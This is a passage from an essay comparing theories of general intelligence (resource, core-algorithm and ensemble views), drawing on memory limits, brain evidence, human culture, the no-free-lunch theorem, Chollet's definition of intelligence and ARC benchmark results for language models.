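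Williams divides the computation into blocks and treats the result of each block as a function of a few earlier results. Whenever a block needs an earlier result, the computer recomputes it instead of storing it. This would still take too much memory if each recomputation needed its own space, so Williams uses a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses memory that already holds other data and restores that data afterwards.

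The method can take time that grows exponentially with √(*t* log *t*). For the million-step computation, it could take something like 2^4,500 steps, so it isn't a practical way to save memory. The theorem matters because it shows that memory is more powerful than time in one respect, since a computer can reuse a memory cell but not a step. It implies that some problems can be solved with memory proportional to their size *n* but take nearly *n*² steps on a standard Turing machine.

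The speed of memory access is a separate limit. Jacob Cannell, whose theory ranked minds by training compute, points out that a chip from around 2022 could do about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes from memory. A model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. Those operations take 0.2 milliseconds, but fetching all the parameters takes 0.2 seconds, a thousand times longer. Companies keep their chips busy by serving many users at once, so that each fetch helps to write a token for every user. The chip then produces more tokens in total, but no user's chain of thought runs faster. Splitting the model across several chips does make it faster, until the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another.

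### Working memory and context

People have a very small working memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven items, and later research suggests it is closer to four. But an item can be a "chunk", a group of things that a person has learned to treat as one. Most people can't remember the letters F, B, I, N, A, S, A, U and N for long unless they notice that the letters spell FBI, NASA and UN.

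Chunking can look like a bigger memory. In a study published in 1980, a student practised remembering digits for more than 200 hours, and the longest list he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner, so he learned to hear 3492 as a mile time of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. His limit for letters stayed at about six. Practice had given him a better code for digits and the long-term knowledge that made the code work, but it apparently hadn't enlarged his short-term memory.

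So compression can substitute for working memory, but only for material a person knows well. On unfamiliar problems, the size of working memory probably matters more, and people who score well on working memory tests tend to reason better. This correlation gives some support to the resource view, though it can't show which one causes the other.

A language model's context is far larger. A context of 256,000 tokens holds about two novels, word for word. Yet GPT-5's low score for working memory suggests that a model can have room for information without using it well. Long contexts also take more computation, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention.

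### Keeping what a model learns

A model's context normally lasts only as long as the conversation or task. Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training, needs more permanent memory. Developers can let a model save notes in a file, but the model has to find and reread them whenever they are relevant, whereas a person who has learned to drive no longer needs the manual.

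A model with fixed parameters can in principle keep learning. With unlimited notes, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, including one that runs a learning algorithm and stores what it learns in the notes. But if the model has 100 billion parameters, each step of that imitation takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. The parameters could instead be updated continually, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Adding memory chips doesn't solve this by itself, because the learner also needs a way to decide what to change and what to keep.

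Steven Byrnes, a defender of the core-algorithm view, doubts that storage is what separates language models from people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge that language models have and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits, so the whole cortex would hold about ten times as much. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to about 10 gigabytes.

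The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so this would be only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that synapses also do calculations, and that a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In June 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also noted that he had confused how much information a brain has learned with how much it can hold. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of ideas that mostly turn out to be wrong.

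Cannell objected that such strong compression would require extra computation, much as saving memory can take more time. Cannell also argued that human-level AI would need around 1,000 graphics chips because each has limited memory. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 stores knowledge compactly but seems to use about a tenth as many operations per "thought" as the relevant part of the brain. This comparison is very rough because it assumes one pass through GPT-3 is like 0.3 seconds of human thought.

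Even if the higher estimate is right, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up ten times as much memory as a person's knowledge would. Anything people can do that such a model can't would then have to come from something other than storage space. But the estimate is based on what language models know, so human knowledge could be much richer.

### Whether notes are a resource or a method

Language models have always been able to write notes and reread them, because they generate text by feeding each new token back in as input. Users got better answers from GPT-3 just by asking it to work step by step. Developers later used reinforcement learning to make models much better at working this way.

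The length of the notes is a resource, since anyone can pay for more tokens, and by the theorem of Le and colleagues there is always some problem for which more would help. On this reading the resource view still holds, but it has to count serial steps separately from total compute. It can no longer predict that a thousand times more FLOP will help with every kind of problem, because a developer might use all of it on width rather than on more serial steps.

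The loop that feeds the notes back in is part of the algorithm. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no realistic increase in width can replace the loop, and adding it lets the same hardware solve problems it couldn't solve before. Such a case would count against the resource view. But it gives the core-algorithm view only limited support, because the loop is a very simple idea that programmers have used since the first computers, and a model with it can still reason badly.

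The loop seems best described as a method, and the number of times a model goes round it as a resource. The loop then helps to answer the threshold question, because a transformer can't carry out long computations without it. If two models both have the loop, the number of steps they take and how well they were trained to use those steps can each explain part of the difference in their ability.

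## Whether there is one algorithm behind general intelligence

Defenders of the core-algorithm view think that today's models lack a method that is more important than the loop and that people use whenever they work something out. Defenders of the ensemble view doubt that people have such a method. Both sides take most of their evidence from brains.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes makes a detailed case for a core algorithm in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). His argument goes roughly like this:

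1. People start billion-dollar companies and go to the Moon without help from any other intelligent beings, so some algorithm can do these things.
2. The most important part of that algorithm runs in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex is a nearly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and it starts from random connections.
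3. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
4. This one brain design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.
5. So general intelligence has a fairly simple core.
6. Nobody has discovered how the cortex works. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation with all the abilities of the cortex, and the existing simulations are unimpressive.
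7. So the core is still undiscovered, and language models don't have it.

Neuroscientists disagree about the second premise. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* quotes Byrnes's estimate that more than 90% of the brain's volume exists solely to learn from scratch, and calls his reading of neuroscience "somewhat iconoclastic". One commenter on Byrnes's essay, who had built models of a deeper part of the brain, thought the cortex builds a model that predicts the world, roughly as a transformer does. On that view, language models lack the brain's other parts, and AGI may need only some additions to a language model.

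The third premise is sound, within limits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. Even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 12,500 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't list the connections, and has to contain instructions for growing a brain that learns.

But instructions that are short by this standard could still be very hard to work out. If only a tenth of the genome matters, that tenth still holds as much information as the text of about 150 novels. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to develop.

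Another commenter argued that the core is probably not a single idea. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so it must have built the brain's algorithm from many innovations, each useful when it appeared. There might be 20 of them, and researchers might need years to find each one. A third commenter argued that evolution's gradual progress doesn't guarantee gradual progress for researchers, and compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

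The seventh step is the weakest. Even if nobody understands the cortex, language models might already do something equivalent, perhaps by a different method. Researchers might also fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in a brain, since neurons can't carry out the standard form of the procedure usually used to train artificial networks. Byrnes says he believes language models will never scale to superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. His argument therefore better supports the claim that another route to general intelligence exists than the claim that language models are on the wrong one.

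### Human-level AI on one gaming chip

Byrnes predicts that a human-level AI would need only about one gaming graphics chip (GPU), both to train from scratch and to run. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second could finish in just over three weeks.

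If he is right, the resource view is badly wrong about what has limited AI so far, because the companies that trained GPT-4 and its successors already had far more compute than general intelligence requires and lacked only the method.

Byrnes bases the estimate mainly on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. He also points out that LSTMs and transformers improve with compute at different rates, so the next method may not follow today's scaling laws. A thousandfold gain from a new method is not absurd, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold by 2023. But that gain was much smaller at small scale, and Byrnes needs a thousandfold gain at a scale that a hobbyist could afford.

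He also expects that getting from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start, as AlphaZero did in chess. Anything that could stop it from going beyond human level would probably have stopped it earlier, so a system that impressed people would have few obstacles left.

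Greenblatt disagrees about the order of events. He expects the first version of any new method to be inefficient, so somebody would make it work on a huge cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could do the same on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation, which would make progress smoother. Even AlphaZero's method took time to pass through the human range in Go. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more compute. He sees about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of everyone else.

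Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if there were a bottleneck. He can't see what it would be once researchers understand the brain in outline, because they could then use 100,000 neuroscience papers to help fill in the details. Greenblatt replies that the bottleneck would be efficiency. A method might at first need a thousand times more compute than a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. Past progress in AI fits Greenblatt's account better, since the transformer's predecessors also worked, but less efficiently.

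### A scaled-up primate brain

The similarity between people and chimpanzees is awkward for the core-algorithm view. If the core is in the cortex, chimpanzees should have it too, since their cortex has much the same structure. But chimpanzees don't build rockets, so either they have the core and lack something else, or a small change to a brain like theirs was enough to create it in people. Ruthenis and Deutsch have to choose the second option because they think general intelligence is all-or-nothing.

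The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel provided the best evidence for the first option. She dissolved brain tissue into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the brains of four men contained an average of 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cortex and most of the rest in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

She then compared species and found that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier, because the neurons get larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times heavier. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, but a primate brain with that many would weigh about as much as ours. The human brain therefore has roughly the number of neurons we would expect in a monkey brain enlarged to the same size. This supports the resource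 view. Jacob Cannell's theory that total training compute ranks minds also predicts that a bigger brain of the same kind should be more capable.

Neuron counts don't explain everything. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as ours. Herculano-Houzel replies that only about 6 billion of those are in the cortex. But another team, using a different counting method, found about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of a pilot whale, more than twice the human number. Pilot whales live in complex societies but have no known technology or science. They also have no hands and can't make fire underwater, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neuron count.

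Another difficulty is that the difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains seems too small to explain the difference in ability. A chimpanzee's cortex has around 7 billion neurons, and ours has only about 2.3 times as many. If brains followed Hoffmann's formula for language models, and parameters grew in proportion to neurons, 2.3 times as many parameters would remove about a quarter of the error due to limited size. It is not obvious that an improvement of that size would take a species from catching termites with sticks to building spacecraft.

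### Language and accumulated culture

Culture could explain how a modest difference in brains led to such a large difference in achievements. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory that people are distinctive because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. On this theory, the intelligence that adapts to the world belongs to a "collective brain" rather than an individual one.

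A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of all it knows. The total is the same kind of sum that a commenter on Ruthenis's essay used, and it levels off at 10 units if *r* is 0.9 and at 100 if *r* is 0.99. A slightly better memory, or a language that makes teaching easier, could let a society know ten times as much without making anyone much better at discovering things.

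In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, and the results fit this theory. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration. Older children would presumably have done better on all the tasks, but they would also have absorbed more culture.

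Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that grow up among people don't develop human-level abilities. Some have learned more than a hundred signs, but none has learned to use grammar as a child does. Byrnes contrasts deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical language (Nicaraguan Sign Language) without ever having been exposed to one, with a language model, which would never produce grammatical text if it were trained on none. The example partly supports both sides. The children clearly brought something to the task that apes lack, but later groups, who learned the language from earlier ones, made its grammar richer.

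The comparison with language models is also complicated by a difference in goals, since a model that only imitates has no reason to invent a language, while the Nicaraguan children wanted to talk to one another. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simple networks from random starting values to cooperate in a simulated world. The networks developed a small code with separate symbols for actions and places, which they combined into messages. This code was far from a human language, but it suggests that the lack of a goal explains part of the difference.

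If culture accounts for most of human intelligence, general intelligence depends less on the brain's algorithm than Byrnes thinks. On the resource view, culture is very good training data that earlier people have already compressed into rules. It would then be unsurprising that a fairly ordinary learning method, trained on most of what people have written, became capable in so many subjects.

### Minds with many parts

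In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson used the importance of shared knowledge to argue for the ensemble view. Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, thought that one team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself until it overtook the rest of the world. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had enormous effects. Hanson replied that people gained their advantage mainly from a new ability to share innovations. He expected useful minds to need many parts and a lot of knowledge, which many teams would improve bit by bit and copy from one another.

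Each of them was partly right about what followed. Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements to language models gave less than a twofold gain, as Hanson would expect, but that two changes accounted for most of the total gain. The more important of the two, the transformer, didn't put one team far ahead of the rest, because Google published it and other teams copied it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing. Aaronson published Pinker's argument, along with a reply, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Engineers have built flying machines, X-ray machines and machines stronger than people, but each uses its own technology, and they share no general "superpower" technology. Likewise, he thinks researchers should study particular mechanisms,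 such as search and pattern-matching, instead of combining them into one variable called intelligence.

Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists attribute to a common factor called *g*. He compares *g* to an overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work. He suggests that *g* reflects the speed of nerve signals, the amount of brain tissue and similar things. This is close to a resource view of the differences between people, though he holds an ensemble view of the mind itself.

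The correlations don't show that there is a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that they would appear even if the mind had only many small abilities that vary independently, as long as each test used many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250 of them, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5.

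Aaronson answered Pinker with the example of a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the general-purpose computer. The sceptic could reasonably ask why one device should play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, since these tasks seem to have nothing in common. Yet one device does all of them. This is a good reply to the claim that unrelated abilities can't share a mechanism, but it doesn't refute the ensemble view, because a phone, which can do all these things because it is universal, still needs a separate program for each.

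Aaronson also replies that it would be surprising if human intelligence were near the limit of what is physically possible. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected people for skill in algebraic number theory. This is a strong argument that superhuman reasoners are possible, whether they have one algorithm or thousands.

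### Faces and Braille

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod calls general intelligence compact if a single method, not a combination of narrower ones, can handle real problems efficiently. DragonGod argues that human intelligence is not compact, mainly on evidence from face recognition. Damage to a particular brain region can leave people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise most objects, and a few people have the opposite problem. If one general method did all visual recognition, damage should affect faces and objects alike.

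Babies also become more specialised as they grow. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Something similar happens with faces from unfamiliar ethnic groups. Psychologists call this perceptual narrowing, and DragonGod takes it as strong evidence against a fully general method even for recognising faces.

But a general learning method can produce specialised parts. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained an artificial network to recognise both faces and objects. It developed largely separate parts for the two without being instructed to. When the researchers switched off the units that mattered most for faces, face recognition declined much more than object recognition. Perceptual narrowing also depends on experience. In a 2005 study, babies who regularly looked at a picture book of monkey faces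 between six and nine months could still tell monkeys apart at nine months.

Blind people provide stronger evidence for a general method. In people who are blind from birth, the brain region that normally handles vision takes on other work, including reading Braille. The region contributes to this reading, since a woman who had been blind from birth lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged it. Researchers have also rerouted the nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles hearing. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the normal visual region do, and the ferrets could use it to see.

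The brain's flexibility has limits, however. Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy whose brain was damaged by meningitis when he was one day old. At 16 he still had severe trouble recognising faces, even though the rest of his brain had his whole childhood to learn the task. So evolution seems to have prepared some regions for particular kinds of work, and experience determines much of what they do.

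The evidence therefore fits a general learning procedure that builds narrow skills, which is close to DragonGod's conclusion. Training in one skill often does little for others. For example, a student who learned to remember 79 digits could still remember only about six letters. Byrnes could accept this, because his core is the learning procedure. Face recognition is evidence against a single method for performing every task, but people could still learn all those tasks by the same method.

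### The no-free-lunch theorem

DragonGod also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, as a reason to doubt that one method could be good at everything. Roughly, the theorems state that all methods of prediction or search do equally well on average over all possible problems.

Suppose a forecaster has seen nine days of weather, each wet or dry, and has to predict the tenth. There are 1,024 possible records of ten such days. Exactly two of them match the first nine days, one ending with a dry day and one with a wet day. If all 1,024 records are equally likely, every forecasting method is right half the time, so predicting rain after nine dry days is as good as predicting another dry day.

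The theorem is correct, but it assumes that all possible records are equally likely. Almost all of those records look like coin flips, unlike real weather. If each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, the rule "same as yesterday" is right 80% of the time. In a world where the weather changed on 80% of days, the rule would be right only 20% of the time, and the two worlds balance out in the theorem's average. We don't live in the second world, so it doesn't matter that the rule does badly there. Yudkowsky made this reply to Chollet, who had used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion.

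DragonGod accepts the reply but thinks that the world may have too little regularity for one method to exploit everywhere. DragonGod suggests that a single compact method is more likely to work well when there is more regularity. One commenter gave a counterexample about finding the highest point in two landscapes. The first is a broad hill covered in random bumps. The bumps make it hard to predict exactly, but a simple method that looks for the hill is the best anyone can do. The second is a flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes. It is very regular once someone knows where the spikes are, but each one has to be learned separately. So whether one method is enough depends on the kind of regularity as well as the amount.

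The theorem rules out a method that is better than all others on every possible problem. It doesn't settle whether the actual world suits one general method, a fixed collection of specialized methods, or a procedure that creates specialized methods as needed.

### How large a new method would have to be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that if language models lack something essential, AGI must be far away. He asks how far back in the history of AI a future AGI and today's language models would have their last common ancestor. Because the human brain is a network of neurons, he expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The missing idea would then be about as large as the transformer (2017), or at most modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

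Alexander estimates when such an idea might arrive using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about that much longer. In its usual form, if *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for the next is *T*/(*T* + *t*).

| Size of the missing idea | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
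|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column because many people who expect language models alone to become AGI think it will take three to five years. I am cautious about any single date because the last column shows that the same rule gives a one-in-four chance of a wait longer than 27 or 48 years.

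The rule doesn't account for changes in research. Alexander thinks it overestimates the wait because there are more AI researchers than ever and AI is starting to help them. He also expects a new method to catch up quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies already have the chips. But the missing idea may be a bigger advance than the transformer. Byrnes, who expects a very different learning algorithm, guesses 5 to 25 years.

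Alexander also argues that companies adopt new methods mainly when adding compute to the old ones stops improving results. If so, new methods keep ability growing. This pattern fits the resource view, but someone still has to find each new method.

### What language models have shown so far

The three views disagree most clearly about the following tests:

| Test | Resource view | Core-algorithm view | Ensemble view |
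|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on one subject and test it on a distant one | Larger models transfer more | Little transfer without the core, and a lot with it | Little transfer at any size |
| Train a brain-like system on one gaming chip | It falls far short of people | It could match people | It falls short until someone adds many other parts |
| Give a model a months-long project in an unfamiliar field | Models gradually manage longer projects | Models without the core keep needing help | Models succeed only where they have the right skills |

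Language models already provide evidence on the first test. Larger versions of Chinchilla, which learned almost entirely from text, compressed pictures and sound better than smaller ones. This favours the resource view over a strict ensemble view. The evidence is weaker for reasoning, because the largest models have trained on nearly every subject and few tests are far from what they trained on. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced new results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory and lattice cryptography. However, it had presumably trained on text about all those fields.

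Nobody has passed the second test, and a failure so far says little, since Byrnes thinks that the necessary algorithm is still unknown.

The third test matters most to Byrnes. His example is running a restaurant. Developers of language models would collect files from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for the model to practise in, whereas a person can start and work out what to do. Greenblatt doubts that the difference matters much if AI can do the extra preparation quickly and cheaply. He adds that people would prepare the same way if one person could learn a job and then share the skill with thousands of copies of themselves.

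Byrnes still held his view in August 2026. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that models get most of their ability from imitating text, and that reinforcement learning mainly makes them better at using it. If a random network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task, imitation raises this to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%, then imitation accounts for about 322 bits of the improvement and reinforcement learning for about 10. One commenter objected that some bits matter much more than others, since facts about bakeries take up space without making a model cleverer, while a powerful learning procedure can fit in 500 lines of code. The objection is especially strong against Byrnes, because a simple core would also take few bits.

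Byrnes also discusses an OpenAI model's proof disproving Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could quickly understand the proof using concepts they already had. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which in 72 hours of training went beyond what chess and Go players had learned over centuries. He thinks language models absorb human knowledge and then adjust it slightly.

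Later results make the word "slightly" harder to defend. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that a result by Claude about prime numbers seems to provide the "new real idea" that the problem needed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In 2025, Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about primes, as an example of how an idea can stay undiscovered despite a large reward. Claude's result did not bring that problem closer to a solution, but a proof made with AI followed in November 2026.

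These proofs show that language models can find important ideas that experts had missed, at least in subjects with a large literature and answers that a computer or an expert can check. If the models lack a core algorithm, either this kind of discovery doesn't require it or the models have found a substitute. Byrnes could still be right that they can't build a new field over many years, as mathematicians did with number theory. He admits he finds it hard to turn this limitation into concrete predictions, but his 2025 essay gave one fairly clear test, which is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

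## Learning from little experience

In Byrnes's restaurant example, the main difference between the person and the language model is how little preparation the person needs. François Chollet thinks the word "intelligence" should refer to this difference.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Leaving out some averaging and weighting, each task adds this amount to the system's score:

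skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure everything except skill. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long. Roughly speaking, if the learner starts with 300 of those bits, its priors are 0.3, and if practice supplies another 300, its experience is also 0.3. The other 400 bits deal with situations that practice didn't cover, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. A learner that reaches full skill (1) scores 0.4/(0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.67. A slower learner that has to see everything twice has an experience of 0.6 and scores about 0.44. If programmers build in the whole solution, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is the score, however well the system performs.

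Nobody can compute these scores exactly, but the formula shows why skill gained from large amounts of data counts for little. Chollet imagines a table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on record and repeats the response stored there. With unlimited recordings of a video game, the table could master that game and still be useless at another. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

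Search like Deep Blue's isn't intelligence by this definition either, because programmers supplied the rules of chess and the search method. But the formula doesn't include how much computation a learner uses, although Chollet suggests that other versions could. A learner that searched through billions of possible rules to explain three examples might score very well. So the definition leaves open whether developers can achieve intelligence by adding computing power.

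Chollet also disagrees that the shortest rule is the best one. Suppose a learner knows that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule might be "true if above zero". If −0.1 is also "true", that rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a good learner keeps details that look useless now, since they may matter later. Like Bennett's objection to short rules, this argument depends on what the world is like.

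*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept reduces to it.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's ARC puzzles, which CompressARC was designed to solve by compression alone, test this kind of efficiency. In one puzzle, the example grids contain a red obstacle and part of a diagonal line. In the answers, the line continues until it meets the obstacle, then bounces off in a new direction. The solver has to work out from the examples alone that lines can bounce, and gets no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

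The format makes it harder to gain skill through advance preparation. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with an average of about three examples, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret from developers. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Most people can solve most of them without practice.

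Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI tests for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while programs that tried many candidate rules had reached up to 50%. Then OpenAI's o3 did far better, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
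| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 per puzzle |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 per puzzle |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% | About $10,000 for the test |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 for the test |
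| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning between moves | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 for the test |

Running the same o3 model with about 172 times more compute roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%. That improvement was expensive compared with the about $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

ARC Prize attributes the much larger jump from GPT-4o to o3 to a new method, and says that giving GPT-4 more compute would not have produced it. It guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so that training may explain some of the score.

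ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder rules. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025, a different version from the preview, scored under 3% on it, according to ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These scores no longer require thousands of dollars per puzzle. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto called the cost per task negligible for an earlier model that scored above 90% on both tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, whose winning programs can run offline.

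### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which began in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person who is new to the game, so it measures experience more directly than the earlier tests. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring squares the ratio of the person's actions to the system's, so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level.

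Every leading model scored below 1% at first. Past experience sometimes misled them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout, much as Chollet's table would match a new situation to the nearest old one.

By September, ARC Prize had reported near-perfect scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could win the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking objects, rules and plans in each game.

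The model's score depended heavily on how much it could remember. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, which raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and lowered the cost. In an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings as fair because they are available to every customer and weren't made for the test. Software written for particular games, by contrast, may not help on others. Claude Opus 4.6 with such software scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

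In December 2026, scores in the standard setup were still below 100%. Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100% when its reasoning was preserved.

AI was still much more expensive than people at these games. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in all, so the $18,817 run cost at least $139 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

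### A tiny network that beat larger ones

A model doesn't need to be large to score high on ARC. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8% and 1.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored lower than the Tiny Recursive Model, but xAI's Grok 4 scored higher, with 66.7% and 16.0%.

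The network stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working numbers that serve as notes. It revises the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle many times. The method mattered, because an ordinary network almost four times as large solved only 21% of ARC-AGI-1. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, doubling the number of layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the total computation similar, lowered the score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network fitted the few training examples too closely.

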